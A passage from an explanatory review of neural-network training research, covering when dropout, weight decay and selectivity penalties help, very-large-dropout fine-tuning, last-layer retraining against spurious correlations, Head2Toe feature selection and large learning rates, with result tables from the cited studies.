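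If the gain comes from spreading reliance across more features, the first penalty should recover most of it and the second should remove it. If the gain comes from how training proceeds, matching the learning rate and the noise should recover it, however much the network relies on a few features. Data-constrained pretraining suits this test because the effect is large. Xu and colleagues measured a gap of 0.46, partly due to other tuning. That is more than twenty times the 0.02 by which Kim and colleagues' estimates of the best possible loss varied between random seeds.

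## When concentrating on few features helps during training

Relying on a few features may help a network learn, even if it makes the finished network fragile. At the start of training the weights are random, so the network has no reliable features to spread its output over. Building on the first few features that separate some of the classes may be the quickest way to lower the loss. If so, discouraging this reliance should do the most harm in the first epochs (passes over the training set).

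### Selective units in the first epoch

Leavitt and Morcos showed that image classifiers need much less class selectivity than they usually develop. To investigate why they develop it, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied how it changes during training in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet for 90 epochs and computed every channel's selectivity index after each epoch.

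Selectivity rose steeply in all four of ResNet-50's modules about a fifth of the way through the first epoch. It stayed high in the last module, at about 0.7, but within three to five epochs it fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 in the first two modules and about 0.4 in the third.

The researchers then deleted channels at several points in training, either from most to least selective or in random order, and compared the damage. In the first and third modules, deleting selective channels hurt accuracy more in the early epochs than later. The trend was less clear in the second module, and random deletion did about the same damage throughout training. But in all three modules random deletion did more damage than selective deletion at every epoch, so selective channels never mattered more than the average channel.

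Ranadive and colleagues tested whether the early surge is necessary by adding a strong penalty on selectivity (α = −20) in the first three modules and varying when it was active.

| Penalty on selectivity | Accuracy compared with no penalty |
|---|---|
| From the start, kept on | Much lower, and still lower after 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, kept on | Almost the same |
| During the first four epochs only | Lower at first, recovered by epoch 20 |

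A network that had trained without the penalty for one epoch could therefore do without most of its selectivity afterwards. But the last row shows that a network that missed the first-epoch surge caught up once the penalty ended. The damage lasted only when the penalty applied from random initialization until the end of training.

The penalty was also very strong. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy loss of ln 1,000, or 6.9. At this strength, lowering the average selectivity by 0.3 reduces the penalty by 6, so an untrained network can lower its total loss almost as much by evening out its channels' responses as by learning the whole task. The same penalty did little harm when applied from epoch 1 onwards, so its size alone cannot explain the damage. Applying an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property from the start would show how much of the damage is specific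 to selectivity. A weaker selectivity penalty, with α = −1, made little difference when applied from the start.

Rewarding selectivity did not help either. It lowered accuracy at every strength the researchers tried, whether applied during the first four epochs or during a single epoch. Both kinds of pressure also made the network predict a few classes too often in the early epochs.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective channels are crude shortcuts. A deep network with random weights behaves almost like a linear one, and ResNets have skip connections that carry a layer's activations past the layers after it, so the last layers could use selective features from the first layers directly. The researchers support this idea with their finding that early and late layers represented images very similarly during the first epochs and much less similarly afterwards. If they are right, the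 selectivity that remains in a trained network is left over from early training. The similarity shows that such shortcuts were possible, but not that the network needed them, and the researchers say that the mechanism remains unknown.

Class selectivity also differs from concentrated reliance, since all the units in the earlier animal network were selective but none were dominant. The experiment is evidence that a network benefits from specialised units early in training, but it does not show whether having only a few of them helps.

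### Starting without dropout

Dropout discourages units from depending on one another (co-adaptation), but Morerio, Cavazza and colleagues (2017) argue in *Curriculum Dropout* that some of this dependence is useful. Random weights are independent of each other, so a network at the start of training has no co-adaptation to remove and is unlikely to overfit. In their view, the network organises itself by forming its first co-adaptations, and training should preserve them. Harmful co-adaptations, which fit peculiarities of the training images, appear later. Their examples of useful co-adaptation are filters that detect faces or wheels, and the similar filters that networks learn from quite different sets of photographs.

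Their schedule starts at zero and approaches the usual dropout rate q:

rate at step t = q · (1 − e^(−10t/T))

Here T is the total number of training steps. With q = 0.5, the rate is 0.05 after 1% of training, 0.32 after 10% and 0.48 after 30%, so it stays close to q for most of training. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over ten runs, for this schedule, a constant rate and the reverse schedule, in which the rate falls to zero.

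| Dataset | No dropout | Constant rate | Falling rate | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 72.4% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.7% | 40.7% | 39.7% | 41.4% |
| Caltech-101 (101 classes of object) | 28.6% | 32.8% | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Caltech-256 (256 classes) | 14.4% | 16.8% | 14.2% | 17.6% |

The rising rate beat the constant one by 0.4 to 0.9 points. A fully connected network on MNIST gained nothing from it. These networks were small and trained without data augmentation, with only 20 images per class for Caltech-101, so overfitting was severe.

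Morerio and colleagues did not measure co-adaptation, and a simpler explanation for their results is that dropout slows early learning, when there is nothing to overfit. The four-feature linear model from an earlier section shows how weakly dropout opposes concentration at that stage. The activations are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the target is 1 and q is 0.5. The squared error pushes each contribution c up at a rate of 2(1 − f), where f is the output, and the dropout penalty pushes it down at a rate of 2c. When the output is 0.1, the strong feature contributes 0.075, so the rates for it are 1.8 up and 0.15 down. If training runs without dropout until the output reaches 0.8, the strong feature contributes 0.6. Turning dropout on then makes the rates 0.4 up and 1.2 down, so the strong feature's contribution shrinks while the weak ones grow.

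This model ends up with 0.2 from each feature whether dropout starts immediately or later. So in a linear model, concentration that develops during an early phase without dropout does not last. A lasting benefit has to come from hidden layers, where the solution depends on the path training takes.

Such a path can also reduce accuracy when the switch is abrupt. Morerio and colleagues trained a network on pairs of overlapping digits without dropout, then suddenly turned dropout on after 10, 20 or 50 epochs. Accuracy dropped at each switch. The network recovered quickly from an early switch, but a late one did lasting harm. This suggests that the network had come to depend on arrangements of units that dropout then broke, and that these arrangements became harder to replace as training went on.

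In *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, Mignacco and Mori (2025) used theory to compute the dropout schedule that leaves the smallest error at the end of training. They studied the same two-layer student network as in their analysis of constant dropout rates. The best schedule starts without dropout and then raises the rate, much like curriculum dropout. The student's inputs are random numbers with no strong or weak features, so the advantage of starting dropout late does not depend on concentrating on a few strong features.

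### Dropout only at the start

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, recommend the opposite schedule for models too small to fit their training data well. They trained ViT-T, a small image-classification transformer, on ImageNet without dropout and with a dropout rate of 0.1. With dropout, the gradients were smaller, yet the weights moved further from their starting point, which suggested that successive steps pointed in more consistent directions.

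To check this, the researchers compared the gradient from each batch with the gradient over the whole training set, using the error

½ · (1 − cosine of the angle between the two gradients)

The error is 0 if the gradients point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. It was lower with dropout for about the first 1,000 steps and higher after that. Averaged over the first 1,500 steps, dropout reduced the error by 14%. Dropout also reduced it by 7% to 19% with two other optimisers and two other architectures.

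Early dropout uses this effect by dropping units only at the start of training. In the main experiments, the dropout rate fell to zero over the first 50 epochs. The table compares early dropout with other schedules for ViT-T trained for 600 epochs, using the best dropout rate for each schedule.

| Schedule | Test accuracy | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 76.3% | 3.033 |
| Constant | 71.5% | 3.437 |
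| Rising linearly from zero | 75.2% | 3.285 |
| Curriculum dropout | 70.4% | 3.490 |
| Falling linearly to zero over all of training | 74.7% | 3.113 |
| Early dropout | 76.7% | 2.996 |

Early dropout was the only schedule that improved accuracy, and it also lowered the training loss. The accuracy gain of 0.4 points is small but larger than the variation between random seeds.

For larger models that overfit, Liu and colleagues found that the regulariser should be applied late in training, as Morerio and colleagues had argued. They used stochastic depth, a relative of dropout that skips whole blocks of layers at random. The larger transformer, ViT-B, reached 77.0% accuracy without stochastic depth, 81.6% with a constant rate, 82.0% with the curriculum schedule, and 82.3% when stochastic depth was off for the first 50 of 300 epochs and constant afterwards. A late start also helped one of the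 three other architectures they tried.

Curriculum dropout is based on the assumption that the network will overfit, and that this risk grows during training. Early dropout is based on the assumption that the network will underfit, and that noise from small batches does the most harm at the start. Which assumption holds depends on the model's size and the amount of data, and neither schedule requires the network to rely on a few features early in training. If concentrating on a few units in the first epochs were essential, dropout in those epochs should have harmed the small transformers, but it did not. However, the researchers did not measure selectivity or reliance, and a dropout rate of 0.1 may be too low to prevent concentration.

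The gradient explanation is uncertain. In its favour, early dropout no longer helped with batches of 8,192 images, whose gradients are already close to that of the whole dataset. But dropout improved the gradient's direction for only about three epochs, while early dropout worked about equally well when it lasted anywhere from 5 to 300 epochs. Early dropout also did not lower the training loss while it was active, even when the researchers measured the loss with all units present.

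Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024), in *STLM Engineering Report*, repeated the experiment with a language model of about 50 million parameters. Early dropout that faded out gradually improved the loss on held-out text only from 2.29 to 2.26, and a version that ended abruptly worsened it to 2.33. Gradient directions varied more with dropout than without it, especially early in training, the opposite of the finding for images. Liu and colleagues (a different group) found that early dropout was worse than none in larger single-pass experiments on BERT and Pythia.

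Lowering the dropout rate during training can still be the best choice for someone who uses dropout for another reason. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) saves computation by skipping whole layers at random during single-pass pretraining. Among schedules with the same saving, lowering the rate to zero gave the lowest loss at every model size, and raising it was clearly worse. The proposed explanation is that early noise makes training explore more possible weights before it settles.

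### Weight decay at different times

Image classifiers do worse when weight decay begins late, so less regularisation at the start does not help in general. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and switched weight decay on or off partway through. Stopping it after about 100 epochs left the test error unchanged at about 5%. Starting it 50 epochs late raised the error to 7%, although the network then trained with decay for the remaining 150 epochs.

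They also applied decay during a single window of 50 epochs. Compared with no decay, a window at epochs 0 to 50 improved test accuracy by 1.92 points, one at 25 to 75 by 1.39 points, and one at 50 to 100 by only 0.24 points. The network with decay at epochs 0 to 50 ended with larger weights than the one with decay at 25 to 75, so small final weights do not explain the benefit. The results were similar on CIFAR-100, with a second architecture and without batch normalisation.

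Feng, Zhang and Tu (2022), in *Activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks reveals two co-determinants for generalization*, stopped weight decay at different times in a small network and traced its benefit to smaller weights. Stopping later, up to about epoch 200, gave smaller weights and a smaller gap between training and test loss. Continuing past that point made no difference because decay and the loss gradient had by then balanced each other. Golatkar and colleagues also found late decay unnecessary, but final weight size did not predict accuracy in their networks, so the two studies disagree about why.

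Language models also benefit more from early decay. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) trained models with 162 million to 3.4 billion parameters using Muon, an optimiser that keeps the size of its updates roughly constant. In the models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, decay during the first 10% of training gave a lower final loss than either no decay or the best constant decay they tried. Decay that lasted equally long but started 60% of the way through training gave a higher loss than both. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) likewise reports that decay that fades in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training step, consistently beats constant decay.

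The benefit can take a long time to appear, so the loss when weight decay ends can be a misleading way to judge a schedule. One model with 1.4 billion parameters was trained with decay for the first 44% of training. When decay stopped, its loss was 0.26 higher than without decay. It caught up only after 73% of training and finished with a loss 0.028 lower.

Arefin and colleagues attribute the effect to smaller weights, which make each step relatively larger. D'Angelo and colleagues explained the effect of constant decay the same way. When decay stopped, the weights were 12% to 16% as large as without decay, and at the end of training they were still 60% to 66% as large. To test the explanation, Arefin and colleagues held a smaller model's weights at a fixed size and imposed the relative step sizes they had recorded in runs with and without early decay. The step sizes from early decay gave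 a loss 0.022 lower than those from no decay, compared with a difference of 0.017 in the original runs. Most of the gain came from steps taken after decay had ended.

This account does not involve features, and it weakens any inference about the value of concentration from the timing of weight decay. If decay spread reliance across features and early concentration were valuable, decay in the first epochs should do harm, but in these experiments it helped. This argument against early concentration fails if decay itself concentrates reliance, as it can in networks with several layers. None of these timing experiments deleted units to check whether it did.

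Weight decay does not always matter most early in training. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) trained small transformers for 20,000 steps on a task they could solve by either reasoning or memorising, and measured their accuracy on shifted data. Decay applied only during a 5,000-step window was four times as strong as decay applied throughout training, to keep the total the same.

| Weight decay | Accuracy on shifted data |
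|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| First quarter of training only | 15% |
| Throughout | 91% |
| Last quarter only | 74% |

Applying weight decay only during a window that began between steps 2,500 and 12,500 worked as well as applying it throughout training. Doshi and colleagues' experiments, in which decay removed memorising units, suggest that decay may help only once the network has memorised some answers. The best time to apply weight decay therefore depends on the task, and a rule based on the early formation of a few features would not have predicted both this result and the one for image classifiers.

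### Keeping only the strongest region

While the experiments so far changed when to regularise, *FocusedDropout for Convolutional Neural Network* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2021) changed what dropout removes, keeping the strongly activated part of a layer and dropping the rest. The method was motivated by measurements on a 56-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. For each correctly classified image, the researchers recorded which of the last layer's 256 channels had the highest average activation. Within a class, the top channel was always one of the same one or two.

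A channel in a convolutional network has an activation for each position in the image. On a random 10% of training batches, FocusedDropout

1. finds the channel with the highest average activation,
2. takes its highest activation and multiplies it by a random number between 0.3 and 0.6 to get a threshold,
3. keeps the positions where this channel exceeds the threshold, and sets all other positions to zero in every channel.

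The researchers used stronger weight decay on these batches because they expected that keeping only the strongest units would cause overfitting. They tested each part separately on CIFAR-100, along with a reversed mask that drops the strong region and keeps the rest.

| Training | Normal weight decay | Stronger decay on 10% of batches |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| Keep the strong region | 74.3% | 75.0% |
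| Drop the strong region | 74.0% | 74.3% |

With normal weight decay, keeping the strong region added 0.6 points of accuracy and dropping it added 0.25. With stronger decay, keeping it added 0.7 points and dropping it added almost nothing. The advantage of keeping over dropping was 0.4 to 0.7 points, averaged over three runs. All these figures are somewhat inflated because Xie and colleagues reported each run's highest accuracy during training. Zhu and Zhao (2020) also report in *TargetDrop* that masking the most informative regions has a regularising effect, so both kinds of mask can improve on ordinary training.

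This is the most direct evidence here that training on a strongly activated part of a layer can help, but the mask selects positions and leaves all the channels active there. The network learns to classify an image from the region that contains the object, and it can use any number of that region's features. Accuracy was highest when 10% of batches used the mask and fell when more did, so the gain came from using the mask occasionally during otherwise ordinary training.

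## Few features or many when fine-tuning for shifted data

For a small task, people usually fine-tune a large pretrained network on a modest dataset, then use it on data that may look different. For example, a classifier fine-tuned on photographs might later have to recognise the same objects in sketches. Researchers disagree about whether such a network should rely on few features or on many.

Suppose four features each identify one of two classes perfectly in the fine-tuning data. If the test data come from the same distribution, one feature is enough, and the others only add weights that could fit noise. But suppose each feature is independently missing from 30% of shifted images. A classifier that relies on one feature must guess whenever it is missing, so it is right 85% of the time. A classifier that can use any of the four must guess only when all four are missing, which happens in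 0.8% of images, so it is right 99.6% of the time.

Zhang and Bottou (2024) use a similar example in *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* to argue for redundant features. In a logistic regression where every feature predicts the label perfectly, they expect training to produce a classifier that relies on one feature because of gradient starvation. If some features are missing from the shifted data, the classifier works only if the one it relies on is still there. The example requires features of unequal strength, since gradient descent from zero gives equally strong features equal weights.

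Zhang and Bottou add that in the linear case, dropout, an L2 penalty and an ensemble trained on random subsets of the features all solve the problem. As the four-feature model showed, this holds for L2 only if the features are of similar size. They also note that the methods are no longer equivalent in networks with several layers, where weight decay on the inner layers favours sparse representations.

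### Strongly and weakly relevant features

Zhang and Bottou call a feature strongly relevant if it lowers the training error of a network that already has all the other features. A weakly relevant feature helps only when some of the others are absent. If two features carry the same information, both are weakly relevant, because each helps only a network that lacks the other.

Ordinary training tends to keep only strongly relevant features, which is efficient as long as the data stay the same. Zhang and Bottou propose also keeping as many weakly relevant features as possible, in the hope that some will be useful after a shift. Researchers can identify these features from the training data, though they can't tell in advance which ones will help.

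Dropout encourages a network to use redundant features, because a redundant feature becomes useful when the mask deletes its duplicates. When the mask keeps a given one of five duplicate features, it deletes the other four only 6% of the time at a dropout rate of 0.5, but 66% of the time at a rate of 0.9. By this reasoning, dropout rates should be much higher than people normally use.

### Fine-tuning with 90% dropout

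Zhang and Bottou tested the idea on four image benchmarks of about 10,000 to 25,000 images each. Each benchmark has four sub-datasets with the same classes but different kinds of image, such as sketches and photographs of the same animals. They fine-tuned a network on three sub-datasets and tested it on the fourth, repeating this with each sub-dataset as the test set. They applied dropout only to the last representation layer, whose activations feed the classifier.

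Both networks, ResNet-50 (25 million parameters) and the transformer ViT-L-16 (304 million), were pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on shifted data, averaged over the four benchmarks. Weight averaging merges the weights of several networks into one network.

| Fine-tuning method | ResNet-50 | ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.0% | 70.5% |
| Ensemble of checkpoints from one run | 72.9% | 70.5% |
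| Weight average of checkpoints from one run | 72.9% | 70.6% |
| Ensemble of several runs | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| Weight average of several runs | 72.3% | 70.4% |
| Dropout rate of 0.9 | 74.0% | 71.4% |

The researchers chose the learning rate and weight decay using accuracy on held-out images of the same kinds as the fine-tuning data, so the shifted data did not influence these settings. With ViT-L-16, dropout added 1.4 points on Terra Incognita, a benchmark of wildlife images, but nothing on Office-Home, which shows household objects.

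Adding ensembles to dropout raised ResNet-50's average accuracy only from 74.0% to 74.6%. A learning rate ten times higher in the last layer helped a little alone, reaching 72.7%, but added only 0.2 points to dropout. These methods may therefore have some of the same effects as dropout, although we cannot tell from accuracy alone whether they lead to the same features.

Results for ResNet-50 varied smoothly with the dropout rate:

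| Dropout rate | VLCS | Office-Home | PACS | Terra Incognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3% | 71.4% | 87.3% | 51.0% | 72.0% |
| 0.5 | 79.7% | 73.1% | 88.0% | 52.4% | 73.3% |
| 0.9 | 80.1% | 73.6% | 88.5% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| 0.95 | 80.4% | 73.0% | 88.4% | 52.3% | 73.5% |

A dropout rate of 0.5 gave most of the gain. Every rate in the table beat ordinary fine-tuning on every benchmark, so the result does not depend on using exactly 0.9.

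The results were very different when Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-50 on VLCS from random weights. The best dropout rate was about zero, and rates above 0.5 lowered accuracy on both shifted and unshifted data.

The benefit of dropout also depended on the pretraining. The results above come from a network pretrained with many kinds of data augmentation. With an older, simpler pretraining recipe on the same ImageNet images, a dropout rate of 0.9 raised average accuracy only from 70.0% to 70.6%. Without dropout, the richer pretraining raised average accuracy by two points over the simpler recipe, and adding dropout raised it by another two.

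Even the random seed used in pretraining can affect how well a fine-tuned model handles shifted data. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 278 models that differ only in their starting weights and the order of their pretraining data. Their pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, yet their accuracy on shifted data after the same fine-tuning varied 7.2-fold. Models that failed on shifted data fitted the fine-tuning task as well as the others. Changing the fine-tuning seed made little difference except in borderline cases. These results support the view that fine-tuning mostly draws on what the model learned in pretraining, although the experiment did not count features.

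### Why fine-tuning tolerates such high rates

Fine-tuning on a small dataset changes the weights of a large network only slightly. Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022), in *Head2Toe*, use this to approximate the fine-tuned network's output by a first-order expansion, which keeps only the effects proportional to the weight changes:

new output ≈ old output + (sum over all units of hᵢ·cᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the activation of unit i in the pretrained network, and cᵢ combines the changes to its outgoing weights with their effect on the output. In this approximation, fine-tuning reweights existing features and creates no new ones. The formula is not an ordinary linear model, because cᵢ can vary between inputs. Evci and colleagues expect a linear classifier on the units of all layers to approximate the formula well if these coefficients are fairly stable.

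In networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, the last representation is the sum of the outputs of all the blocks, so dropping units there disrupts the contributions of every block at once. Zhang and Bottou conclude that heavy dropout prevents a network from creating features, which is a nonlinear task, but still lets it use features it already has.

The noise formula for linear models shows why the number of useful features matters. For a given input, the standard deviation of the output under dropout, relative to its mean, is

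√( q / ((1 − q) · N) )

where N is the effective number of features. At q = 0.9 the fluctuation is 95% of the output if N = 10, but only 7% if N = 2,048, the width of ResNet-50's last representation. A network with many redundant features can still learn under such noise. A network that has learned only a few useful features receives mostly noise, which would fit the failure from scratch.

The size of the benefit is in doubt, however. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *High-Rate Mixout*, could not reproduce Zhang and Bottou's results under the standard settings of DomainBed, a common test suite for shifted data. They suggest this could be because Zhang and Bottou used SGD instead of Adam or trained for twice as many steps. In another test, with a smaller transformer on Office-Home, accuracy collapsed at dropout rates above 0.1.

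Aminbeidokhti and colleagues propose replacing deletion with mixout, which swaps a random share of the fine-tuned weights for their pretrained values at each step. Swap rates of 0.9 for transformers and 0.8 for ResNets worked best. With one training run, the method was about as accurate on shifted data as ensembles of 18 models. The researchers attribute much of the benefit to mixout discouraging the weights from moving far from their pretrained values. Very large dropout might also work partly by preserving what the network learned in pretraining, in which case the gain would not require the classifier to spread its output over more features. Zhang and Bottou did not delete units from the finished networks to test this.

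### Removing misleading features from the last layer

Redundant features protect against features that disappear, but some features become misleading on shifted data. In Waterbirds, a standard test of this problem, a network must distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in images made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. Researchers report the worst-group accuracy, which is the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background.

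Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on these images and got a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. The same network reached 93.7% on the test birds against a plain grey background, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on such images. It had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

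Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with an L1 penalty, on a small dataset in which every combination of class and misleading feature is equally common.

They tested the method on two image datasets and two text datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Task | Misleading feature | Ordinary training | New last layer |
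|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA, blond or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, how two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments, toxic or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Accuracy on test data with the same mix of groups as the training data fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points. A misleading feature is useful as long as the correlation holds, so removing it lowers accuracy if the data do not shift.

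The researchers chose L1 because they had few balanced examples, about 500 on Waterbirds, for 2,048 features. L1 raised worst-group accuracy by 5.2 points on Waterbirds, from 87.7% without a penalty, and by 2.3 points on CelebA, from 86.0%. They did not report L2, so these results show that a penalty helped but not that it needed to be sparse. They also averaged the weights of ten classifiers, each trained on a different balanced sample. On CelebA, averaging three classifiers instead of using one raised worst-group accuracy from 85% to 88.6%. Classifiers trained on different samples may select different features, so averaging can bring back some features that a single classifier discards.

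Stronger weight decay in the original training increased reliance on the background. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised it from 0.001 to 0.01, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 74.9% to 24.1%. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy to 88.0%, so the network had still learned the bird features. Without data augmentation, the same increase in weight decay lowered worst-group accuracy only from 73.4% to 66.4%.

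Last-layer retraining also depends on good features from earlier training, because new last-layer weights cannot use a feature that the network has not learned. A network trained on Waterbirds from random weights reached only 53.9% after retraining. In another test, the top half of each image showed a simple digit and the bottom half showed a harder photograph that defined the class. When the digit always matched the class in training, the researchers could not decode the photograph's class well from the network's features.

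The balanced data may matter more than the small number of features. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) retrained last layers on the same four datasets without any explicit penalty. Retraining on new examples with the same group balance as the training set did not improve on ordinary training, but retraining on better-balanced examples greatly raised worst-group accuracy. Balanced data show which features are reliable, and L1 helps the classifier use that information when examples are scarce.

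Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined which units last-layer retraining keeps. On Waterbirds, 65% of the retrained weights were zero, leaving about 720 units. When the task was to separate malignant from benign skin lesions, 96% were zero, leaving about 80. Nearly half of the benign training images in that task showed a coloured patch on the skin, and no malignant image did.

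Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94% to 78%. Le and colleagues mapped the image regions that activated individual units and found that retraining had switched off units that responded to patches. But it kept some units that responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. Selecting few units therefore did not fully remove the misleading feature, because a single unit can respond to both the lesion and the patch.

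### Selecting features from all layers

Evci and colleagues also argue for selecting features, but from a much larger pool. A linear probe, the usual low-compute alternative to fine-tuning, trains a new classifier on the last representation only. Their method, Head2Toe, collects activations from all layers of the frozen network, which can amount to more than a million features. It first trains a classifier on all of them with a group L1 penalty, which here is the sum of the lengths of the features' outgoing weight vectors. It then keeps the features with the longest vectors and trains a new classifier on them without a penalty.

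They tested it on 19 image classification tasks with 1,000 training examples each. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the last representation | 57.0% | 52.8% |
| All layers, L2 penalty | 63.3% | 61.8% |
| All layers, L1 penalty | 64.6% | 62.4% |
| All layers, group L1 penalty | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| Head2Toe | 65.8% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 63.6% | 63.2% |

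Most of the improvement over the linear probe came from making more layers available. Feature selection then added 1.5 points over the L2 penalty on ViT-B/16 and 2.5 on ResNet-50. The gain over the linear probe was largest for tasks least like ImageNet, such as estimating distances in computer-generated scenes. Pretraining on ImageNet does not train the last layers to keep that kind of information, but earlier layers may still contain it.

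In a separate test with ResNet-50, the researchers varied how many of 29,800 features they kept, and accuracy was highest at around 1,000. Accuracy also rose with the number of candidate features, so Head2Toe does best when it selects a small share of a large set. For most tasks, features selected for another task worked worse, so it isn't safe to discard features before knowing the later task.

Head2Toe and very large dropout address different kinds of shift. Head2Toe's 19 tasks differ from ImageNet, but its classifier trains on labelled examples of the same kind as its test images. Zhang and Bottou's networks, which use very large dropout, have no labelled examples of the shifted images. Fine-tuning did worse than Head2Toe on several tasks even though it can adjust every weight, which fits the idea that with 1,000 examples, choosing among features is more useful than changing them.

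### Large learning rates

A large learning rate can make a network rely less on misleading features without separate balanced data. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues trained several architectures on images with a simple misleading feature and a harder reliable one. In one dataset, each image showed two handwritten digits. The left digit determined the class, and a brighter right digit agreed with it in 97.5% of the training images.

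Larger learning rates, up to the point where training broke down, gave higher accuracy on test images in which the misleading feature no longer predicted the class. They also made the networks more compressible, which the researchers measured by removing between 10% and 90% of the units or filters and recording how much test accuracy remained. A pretrained transformer fine-tuned on CelebA with AdamW gave similar results.

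They attribute the robustness to the few training images in which the two features conflict. Networks tend to learn the simple feature first, and a large learning rate quickly makes their predictions confident. Suppose a batch has 39 images where the features agree and one where they conflict, and the network relies entirely on the misleading feature. If the network's output is 1 in favour of that feature's class, the cross-entropy loss is 0.31 on each agreeing image and 1.31 on the conflicting one, which contributes 10% of the batch's loss. If the output is 5, the losses are 0.007 and 5.0, and the conflicting image contributes 95%. Training then strongly reduces the network's reliance on the misleading feature, almost as if most of the batch had been conflicting images.

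In line with this, test accuracy was higher at learning rates where the conflicting images made up a larger share of the loss at some point in training. Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge they do not yet have a full explanation. The proposed mechanism also requires some conflicting images, so it does not help if the correlation is perfect in the training data.

With an 18-layer ResNet, large learning rates matched or outperformed L1 and L2 penalties, smaller batches and several other settings on the combination of robustness, compressibility and use of the reliable feature. Adding L1 or L2 to a large learning rate sometimes improved the combination further. The comparison did not include dropout.

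A network that is both compressible and robust does not necessarily rely on few features, because the units that can be removed may either do little or duplicate others. Barsbey and colleagues' other measurements indicate that the networks relied on better features, but not how many they used.

### When each approach wins

The choice depends on what one knows about the shift. In the example at the start of this section, features only went missing, so having more of them could not hurt. Now suppose that on shifted data each feature independently points to the wrong class in 30% of the images. One feature is right 70% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 84% of the time. If each feature instead points to the wrong class in 60% of the images, one feature is right 40% of the time and the vote only 32%. Spreading reliance without knowing which features are reliable therefore makes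 sense only if most of them are likely to stay reliable.

The features' independence also matters. Suppose a network has ten features that respond to the background and two that respond to the bird, all equally strong. A classifier that weights them evenly still follows the background whenever the background and the bird conflict. Having ten background features protects against the loss of any one of them, but not against a change of background. Dropout can't correct this, because on the training data a background feature predicts the class well even when the others are missing.

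A few labelled examples can help more than redundancy here. In a balanced dataset, a background feature agrees with the class half the time. If 2,000 misleading features each agreed or disagreed independently at random, about two would match all of ten balanced examples by chance, and almost certainly none would match all of twenty. Real features are noisier and often overlap, so more examples are needed in practice, but with enough of them a classifier can drop the misleading features and rely on the few that remain.

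Without such examples, one can't tell in advance which of several equally predictive features will stay predictive, so keeping many is safer. Zhang and Bottou tested this situation. If the training set has some conflicting examples but no labels to identify them, a large learning rate may increase their influence. If it has no conflicting examples, one has to use outside knowledge to choose between features, for instance that the background does not determine a bird's species.

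A classifier can use few features even when the layers below it have learned many. Head2Toe did best when it selected from a large pool of candidate features, and last-layer retraining worked only when the network had already learned the reliable features. Discarding features during pretraining would remove them before anyone knows which ones the later task needs, whereas a sparse last layer leaves the features below it available for another classifier.

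## Selecting the strongest features after training

After training, one can select features separately for each input without changing any weights, but the retrained last layers in the previous section use the same features for every input. In the earlier network with ten units for each kind of animal, a selection rule could keep the ten heron units for a picture of a heron and the ten owl units for a picture of an owl.

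Selection after training is reversible, because one can still use the full set of features for other purposes. A network that has learned to depend on a few features doesn't offer this choice. In the four-feature linear model, L1 training sets the weights of the three weak features to zero, so no selection rule can bring them back. After dropout training, each of the four features can supply some output.

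### When leaving out weak features helps

Suppose one strong feature adds a signal of 3 to the output, along with random noise whose standard deviation is 1. A hundred weak features each add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the noises are independent, their variances add up to 1 + 100 · 0.04 = 5, so the total noise has a standard deviation of about 2.24.

- With the strong feature alone, the ratio of signal to noise is 3.
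- With all the features, if the weak ones carry no signal, it is 3/2.24 = 1.34.
- With all the features, if each weak one carries a signal of 0.05, it is 8/2.24 = 3.58.

Weak features are worth keeping if together they raise the total signal by a larger factor than the total noise. Here they multiply the noise by 2.24, so each needs a signal above 0.037.

The number of weak features also matters. If each has a signal of 0.05, adding ten lowers the ratio to 2.96, and it takes 24 to bring it back to 3. Testing the features one at a time would reject all hundred, although adding the full set improves the ratio.

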